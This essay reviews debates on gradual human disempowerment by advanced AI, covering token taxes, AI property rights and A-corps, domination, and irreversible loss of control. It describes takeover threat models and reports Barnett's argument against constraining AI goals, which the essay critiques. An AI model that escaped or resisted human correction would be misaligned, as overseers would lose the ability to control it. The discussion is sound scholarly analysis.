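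Attempts to fix the problem can also move it elsewhere. Suppose a woman pays $15,000 a year in tax from her wages. After she loses her job to AI, the state taxes AI companies and pays her $30,000 a year. Her income may be secure for now, but she depends on a state that no longer relies on her taxes. If people also ask the state to protect them from harmful AI-made propaganda, it gains more power over what they read.

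Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to a rentier state, which lives on oil or other natural wealth rather than taxes on its people's work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, make the same comparison but overstate it, writing that most citizens of states like Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on jobs, health care and subsidies for their citizens, though those citizens have little say in how they are governed. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a democracy before it found any, and its voters still control the money. These cases suggest that a government that doesn't need its people's taxes can stay undemocratic more easily, but not that it must impoverish them or that an established democracy will collapse.

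Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies bill for. At a rate of 10 per cent, the country where a customer lives would collect 10 cents on each $1 of use, so countries without AI companies of their own would benefit too. The researchers want governments to pass the tax while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens. It could prevent a budget crisis, but a government that lived on token taxes would depend on AI use much as Saudi Arabia depends on oil. The tax would do more to keep citizens in control if the money went directly to them under a law that was hard to reverse.

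Democracies already support millions of people who neither work nor fight, which is some evidence against a strict version of the argument. Pensioners do well in many countries because they vote. But they live among a working majority that has its own reasons to keep elections meaningful, and nobody has seen what happens without such a majority.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

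Tom Davidson disagrees with much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He accepts that people might stop earning wages, but argues that humans would by default still own the capital. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to those owners. If the systems earned wages, competition from new copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that.

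Davidson also doesn't see why competition would force owners to give their capital away. An owner who is too slow to manage her AI systems can leave them to make as much money as possible and still keep the profits. People with money to spend would also keep much of their influence over culture, because they would decide what to read and watch. Davidson expects that people who choose badly will do visibly worse, so others will copy those who are flourishing.

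Davidson's main point concerns the few dozen people who run the most powerful states and AI companies. If their AI systems are aligned, these people can ask for honest advice and will hear about any approaching loss of control. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep. Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would all gradually lose power under these conditions. He guesses that a future in which alignment succeeds and everybody still loses power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

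This is a strong reply to the claim that all of humankind would lose control, but most people could still lose it. Davidson agrees that states might stop serving citizens whose work they no longer need, and that power could pass to a small number of officials, executives and owners of capital. Someone with no capital and no job could then be subject to those people as Hume's creatures are to their masters.

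The reply also relies on property rights. A shareholder who lets AI systems run everything keeps the profits only if the systems, the courts and the government still treat the shares as hers. Davidson can assume this if AI systems are aligned and some people still control the state, but those people might not bother to protect a shareholder they had no use for.

Davidson thinks Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is most distinctive if AI systems are somewhat misaligned but not seeking power, and he doubts they would stay that way. He argues that systems that were aligned well enough would help people finish the work of alignment, while systems that were misaligned enough would sabotage it. He also thinks a gradual problem gives people time to respond.

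Davidson then tries to build the best case against his own view. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival countries, and customers prefer AI systems that flatter them. People come to believe that AI systems deserve to pursue their own projects, partly because this belief excuses what is already profitable. A minority still wants truthful advice and tries to keep control of its money, but these people start fewer AI companies and use AI less, so their share shrinks. In this version, people notice that they are losing control but stop minding. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected.

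### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection to Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, in which each loss of influence makes the next more likely and little counteracts the process. He calls this technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He quotes a historian who compared an invention to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

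Jedlička expects conflict instead. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose salaries and investments depend on AI, opposed by people who have lost their jobs or independence to it. Many of those people would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. He also expects the outcome to vary from place to place, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions.

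The upheaval might begin before the technology is ready. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people's expectation of extremely advanced AI. Customers who expect their bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who expect AI to replace them might bring down a government while they still have jobs.

He is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about revolt beyond suggesting that an AI-powered security force could suppress it. But his examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will win. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the looms stayed in use. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023, but they had leverage because the studios still needed people to write scripts. Kulveit and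 colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage.

A strike or a tax revolt works best while employers and governments still depend on the people taking part, so early resistance could change the outcome even if the same movement would fail twenty years later. Davidson's advice to deal with problems as they emerge is therefore risky, because people may understand the problem better later but have less power to do anything about it.

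### Whether AI systems may own property

Davidson's argument that income will go to people depends partly on the fact that an AI system can't own anything under American law, because it isn't a legal person. A company is a legal person, so it can own a factory, sign contracts and appear in court, but humans have to run it, at least formally. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be natural persons.

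Several American states have moved to keep AI from gaining legal personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 against granting personhood to AI, animals or parts of the natural environment, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. Lawmakers there were partly concerned about campaigns to give legal rights to rivers and lakes. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 went further, proposing to bar AI systems from owning land, intellectual property or financial accounts, and from serving as company directors or managers. By contrast, the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots in 2017, but the European Commission never proposed a law to create it.

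Banning AI systems from owning property keeps the formal human share of wealth at 100 per cent and blocks the most direct way for returns to go to AI systems, but it does less to keep humans in control of that wealth. An AI system that manages a pension fund can move billions of dollars it doesn't own, and one that knows the password to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the contents whatever the law says. An AI system could also persuade or pay somebody to hold property for it. Companies often incorporate in one state and operate in others, so a single state that let AI systems own property might weaken the ban elsewhere unless the other states refused to recognise its AI-run companies.

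Arbel and colleagues propose to let AI systems run companies openly. Their "A-corp" would have human owners and AI managers, and it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The owners would give an AI manager a digital certificate, and only contracts and payments made with that certificate would count as the company's. The manager could pass limited permissions to other AI systems, much as an executive lets an assistant spend up to $500.

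Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp mainly to solve a problem of blame. If dozens of AI agents from several developers cooperate on a task and somebody gets hurt, it may be impossible to tell which agent was responsible, or even how many there were. An injured person could use the A-corp's certificate to find a company with assets and its human owners. The threat of damages might also influence the AI managers directly, since they would need money and computing power for whatever they wanted to achieve and so would have a reason not to lose the company's money in court. Arbel and colleagues expect companies that give permissions to unreliable AI systems to waste their resources and fail, leaving those whose managers share a stable set of goals.

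This resembles Hanson's reason for expecting the strong to respect the law. AI managers whose projects depend on contracts and bank accounts have something to lose if courts stop working, while systems that can't hold property, even through a company, have less reason to care. On this view, the state bans could remove one motive for AI systems to support the rules that protect people. But property also gives a system resources, and the mayors of the palace became dangerous to their kings once they had their own land and soldiers.

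The A-corp is meant to avoid this by leaving ownership with people. But Arbel and colleagues expect the goals of a surviving A-corp to match those of its senior AI managers, which may differ from its owner's. The owner might collect dividends for years without having any influence over what the company did. Her control would depend largely on whether she could take the certificate back and give it to a different manager, and on whether a court would enforce her decision if the first manager refused to give it up.

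## Whether people are worse off without control

Even if people lose control of the future, Grace and Young could be wrong to conclude that this will probably be bad for people. Imagine a queen who owns three palaces, has never been in danger, and chooses her meals, her friends, her books and where she spends the summer. Her regent decides everything else, including taxes, laws, wars and who will govern after she dies. It isn't obvious that she is worse off than a queen who rules.

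Whether people are worse off without control depends partly on who would otherwise have it. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from a democracy losing it. Even the person who loses control may benefit, as a queen might if a regent took power before she could start a ruinous war.

### Three kinds of disempowerment

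Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination is illegitimate power to get somebody to do things they otherwise wouldn't do. Incapacitation is the loss of a person's ability to build a good everyday life, with food, shelter, friends and something worthwhile to do. Disenfranchisement is humankind's loss of influence over how civilisation develops.

The queen can do almost anything that makes a day pleasant, so she is not incapacitated, but she is almost completely disenfranchised on the scale of her kingdom. It is harder to decide whether the regent dominates her. A basketball coach has power over his players, but Bales doesn't count this as domination because they have agreed to it and he uses it to improve their skills. Suppose the regent keeps the queen comfortable only because she signs papers quickly when she is content. Bales thinks this is still domination, because the regent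 doesn't use his power for her benefit, even though she does benefit from it. Bales would weigh the harm of being dominated against her comforts.

Powerful AI systems wouldn't necessarily disempower people in any of these ways. Bales distinguishes power over others from "power-to", the capacity to get things done. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains money and influence, and her patients gain years to pursue their own plans. AI systems would have reason to seek power-to because money and technology help with almost any goal. But an argument that moves directly from "AI systems will gain power" to "people will lose power" uses "power" in two different senses.

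AI systems might control people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. But a sufficiently capable system would have no use for human labour and face no threat from people. This route to disempowerment therefore requires systems that can overpower people but still gain from doing so, a range of capability that Bales calls a Goldilocks zone. If capabilities rise gradually, systems should pass through this zone, unless any system able to overpower people is already too capable to gain from controlling them. Force would also have to work better than trade, and people could retaliate using AI systems they still controlled.

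AI systems could also take land, energy and materials that people need without controlling anybody. How much they would take depends on their goals. A program that has one minute to advise on a single share trade needs very little, but one that tries to make as much money as possible, for as long as possible, can always use more.

Bales considers the existing arguments for such extreme ambitions speculative, but his doubts concern AI systems that actively seize power. He mentions but sets aside a slower possibility, in which widespread use of AI makes the world too complicated for people to understand or direct. The argument from inferiority mostly concerns this slower possibility, so it doesn't depend on a Goldilocks zone or insatiable machines. However, it gives more reason to expect disenfranchisement than incapacitation, because people who can't direct society may still live comfortably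 in it.

### A kind master

Some philosophers think the queen has suffered a serious harm even if her regent is devoted to her. They belong to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which defines freedom as not being at anybody's mercy. In Philip Pettit's version, one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere arbitrarily in her choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces him to take account of her interests as she sees them. Pettit compares a dominated person to a horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider can tighten the reins at any time.

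Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to AI systems that are far more intelligent than people and wish them well. He argues that people would be like the pets of kind owners. The queen's regent has never refused her a summer by the sea, but he could close the house tomorrow and she couldn't stop him. She may therefore laugh at his jokes and avoid subjects that annoy him. Pettit's "eyeball test" for this asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery.

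The welfare view is that only outcomes matter, so a power the regent never uses harms the queen only through its effects, such as the flattery and the worry. Suppose she trusts him completely, never flatters him, and is right to trust him. She is then unharmed on the welfare view, but harmed almost as much as before on the republican view. No experiment could settle which view is right. One way to find out which you hold is to ask whether the queen should give up anything for a right to overrule the regent if she knew for certain that she would never want to use it.

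Sparrow also considers an AI system that asks people what they want and then carries it out. He thinks people would still be unfree, because citizens are free only if they can challenge their government's decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. He doubts that people could overthrow a superintelligent AI. A guarantee that the AI would never want to harm people wouldn't satisfy him, because he thinks it would have to be unable to harm them. Permanently fixing its motives would also make any mistake about people's interests permanent. He concludes that people have strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence.

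Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that the same argument would give us reason to hope that God doesn't exist, because even a perfectly good God could interfere in our lives whenever he chose, and we couldn't remove him. Luck then compares two futures in which advanced technology makes people decadent and frightened, and they decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one, a friendly AI can't act against human interests, so the attack goes ahead. In the other, the AI can act against human interests and stops the attack. Luck prefers the second future and thinks we should want to be as free as possible, except where somebody has the right reasons to stop us.

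The aliens gain most from this exception. Luck says that the second future isn't better for people in terms of their own interests at the time, so his example shows that dominating people can be right without showing that it is good for them. He also cites an argument that parents should be able to dominate their children, because care and intimacy would be impossible otherwise. The children do benefit in this case. But children grow up, and Luck doesn't claim that adults are like children in this respect. He also isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

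Pettit also treats domination as a matter of degree, so a republican doesn't have to regard every delegate as a master. A regent the courts can restrain dominates the queen less than one nobody can restrain.

### Her own life and the kingdom's future

A shepherd in the queen's mountains might never notice the regency. She decides when to move her sheep and whom to marry, but she has never made decisions about taxes or war. Like her, most people today control a lot of their own lives but have only a tiny share in any larger decision. A voter in a country of 100 million loses little personal influence if elections stop mattering, but she and the other voters lose an ability they had only together, such as removing a bad government.

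Control comes in levels, and Chin and colleagues note that one person can be in control of a situation while another is not. The queen still controls her dinner, but only the regent controls the country. She also isn't necessarily disempowered in the individual sense used by Sharma and colleagues, who contrast it with gradual disempowerment, which they call "a more permanent, structural, and pervasive form".

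The two levels are connected, though. If the regent dams a river to power his factories, he may flood the valley where the queen goes riding, without giving her any orders. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that whoever plants trees or poisons a forest decides what later generations can do. The queen therefore controls her own life only as long as the regent's larger plans happen not to interfere.

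Bales imagines a more extreme separation, in which people keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems run the rest of the Milky Way. People and their society could flourish, yet they would have no say in almost everything civilisation did. Their wealth could keep growing while their share of the total approached zero. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment, because the answer depends partly on whether the situation is bad and on whether the AI systems build something worthwhile.

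On the welfare view, the answer depends on what welfare is, and people disagree about that. Suppose the queen wants most of all for her country never to conquer its neighbours, and the regent conquers them the year after she dies. He has harmed her if her welfare includes getting what she wants, but not if it consists only of her experiences. Similarly, if AI systems did something pointless with the galaxy a million years from now, whether people living happily on Earth today would lose anything depends on what their welfare includes.

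### If AI systems matter morally

The discussion so far has left out the AI systems' own interests. Chin and colleagues cite the ethicist Sven Nyholm, who argues that control over oneself is usually good, but control over somebody else can be slavery. If AI systems matter morally, people's control over them could be a wrong rather than a safeguard.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, separates violent disempowerment from the peaceful kind, in which people's share of wealth, prestige and decisions shrinks but they keep their rights and aren't robbed. He thinks individual people could do very well in the peaceful case, as many aristocrats did during the Industrial Revolution. We let children grow up, become independent and perhaps become powerful. If an AI system had the same mental capacities that lead us to give adults their freedom, Barnett sees no moral reason to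 deny it that freedom just because it runs on chips.

Barnett also imagines parents who have their children genetically engineered to serve them. If a child developed a harmless wish of her own, such as collecting paperclips, the parents would rewrite her mind. Most people would find this horrifying, and he thinks much work on AI alignment has the same structure. He accepts that we know far more about how children turn out than about how AI systems will, so he favours granting freedoms gradually and restricting systems that behave dangerously. He expects AI systems to have less reason to rebel if they can pursue their goals legally.

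Barnett's argument depends on AI systems having minds that matter morally. He expects advanced systems to have complex preferences and probably some form of consciousness. *Artificial Persons* (2026) offers another basis for moral importance, arguing that an AI system could in principle be a person without feeling anything. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls, for whom a person needs a sense of justice and a conception of what is worth pursuing. Others think Barnett's standard is too low. In a discussion on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a page of informal notes, one participant objected to treating AI systems as morally worthy simply because they have goals, and to welcoming any such systems as humankind's successors.

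The regent could matter morally as much as the queen and still neglect her. Bales notes that people who want humankind to survive now make many decisions, and that disenfranchising people would remove this protection. Barnett rules out the worst results by considering only peaceful transitions, but that assumes much of what proponents of the argument from inferiority question. People would need to know beforehand that the transition would stay peaceful once they could no longer enforce the peace.

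In the earlier *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett's conclusion about alignment research also depends on whose interests count. He very tentatively judges the research roughly neutral for someone who cares about total welfare, regardless of which beings have it. He thinks it is much more clearly good for someone who cares about preserving the human species or about people alive now. Grace and Young's premise is about what is bad for people, so the second judgment is the relevant one. Barnett's moral argument is mainly a reason to think that something bad for people might still be acceptable overall.

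A reader of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* disputed even the neutral conclusion. They expected nearly all moral value to come from beings who deliberately try to create it, and very little from economic activity as a by-product. If so, a busy economy of conscious AI systems might produce only a tiny fraction of the moral value it could, unless some of those in charge were trying to do good.

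Suppose a country of 50 million people creates 500 million AI systems that matter as much as people do. If each person and each AI system gets one vote, the AI systems have 91 per cent of the votes, and this might be just. But Bales argues that even if an outcome is just once such systems exist, it may not be one that people should have chosen beforehand, when they could still have decided not to create the systems.

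### Losses that can't be undone

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky warned, in a remark that Sparrow quotes, that "once the computers got control, we might never get it back". Being unable to regain control would matter a great deal to the queen, because she can't be sure that her regent is good when she appoints him, and her remedy if she has misjudged him is to dismiss him.

Suppose a queen will reign for 50 years. Governing for herself is worth 60 to her each year, a good regent is worth 100, and a bad one is worth nothing. If she can never dismiss the regent, she should appoint him only if she thinks he has more than a 60 per cent chance of being good. If she can dismiss a bad regent after five years and then govern for herself, a 14 per cent chance is enough, because she would lose only 300 by appointing a bad one, rather than 3,000.

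A longer future makes the difference larger. If the same choice covered 5,000 years, a five-year trial would be worthwhile with a 0.2 per cent chance, while a permanent appointment would still require a chance of more than 60 per cent. People should therefore be willing to try AI delegates they don't fully trust, but very reluctant to give even fairly trustworthy ones power that nobody can take back.

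This depends on the queen recognising a bad regent within five years and on his leaving when she tells him to. A wider capability gap makes both less likely. She might also dismiss a good regent by mistake, or because he was about to stop her from doing something terrible, as the AI does in Luck's second future. But republicans and people who care only about welfare can agree that she should usually keep the power to dismiss him. Republicans value it because it makes her less dependent on his goodwill, and the others as insurance.

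Permanence also affects whether a loss of control is an existential risk. Under AI Impacts' definition, a drastic loss of long-run influence is enough, whether or not people suffer. The argument could then establish an existential risk without its last premise, which would matter only for judging how bad the loss is.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a stricter test, which is met only if people lose their influence with no realistic way to restore it and the loss drastically reduces humankind's future potential. This could happen even if people are prosperous. People can avoid this outcome without supervising every decision, but they need institutions through which they can challenge decisions and change the goals that AI systems pursue.

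The paper distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from their chance of keeping or regaining it. An eight-year-old queen whose regency ends when she turns sixteen has very little influence but good prospects. A country that still gets its way on most questions, but has abolished every procedure for removing its AI administrators, has more influence but worse prospects, so it is in greater danger of an existential loss.

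An estimate that considers only disasters can miss this danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides the probability of an existential outcome into a part that involves a catastrophe and a part that doesn't:

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* given *C*) + P(*E* without *C*),

where *C* is an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilisation and *E* is a permanent existential outcome. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent and one catastrophe in ten is existential. That contributes 0.5 per cent. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that people permanently lose control without any catastrophe, the total is 2.5 per cent, and four-fifths of it comes from the quiet route.

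Showing that a loss is permanent is much harder than showing that it has lasted a long time. Fujiwara regents had dominated Japan's court for about two centuries when Emperor Go-Sanjō began to govern for himself, so anyone who had called the emperors' loss permanent in 1050 would have been wrong. Anyone who calls a loss permanent has to explain why every realistic way of reversing it will keep failing. This is difficult with a human regent, because he will eventually die and the ruler's heirs will have another chance to take back control. They might never get that chance if the regent were an AI system that could copy itself and maintain its own hardware.
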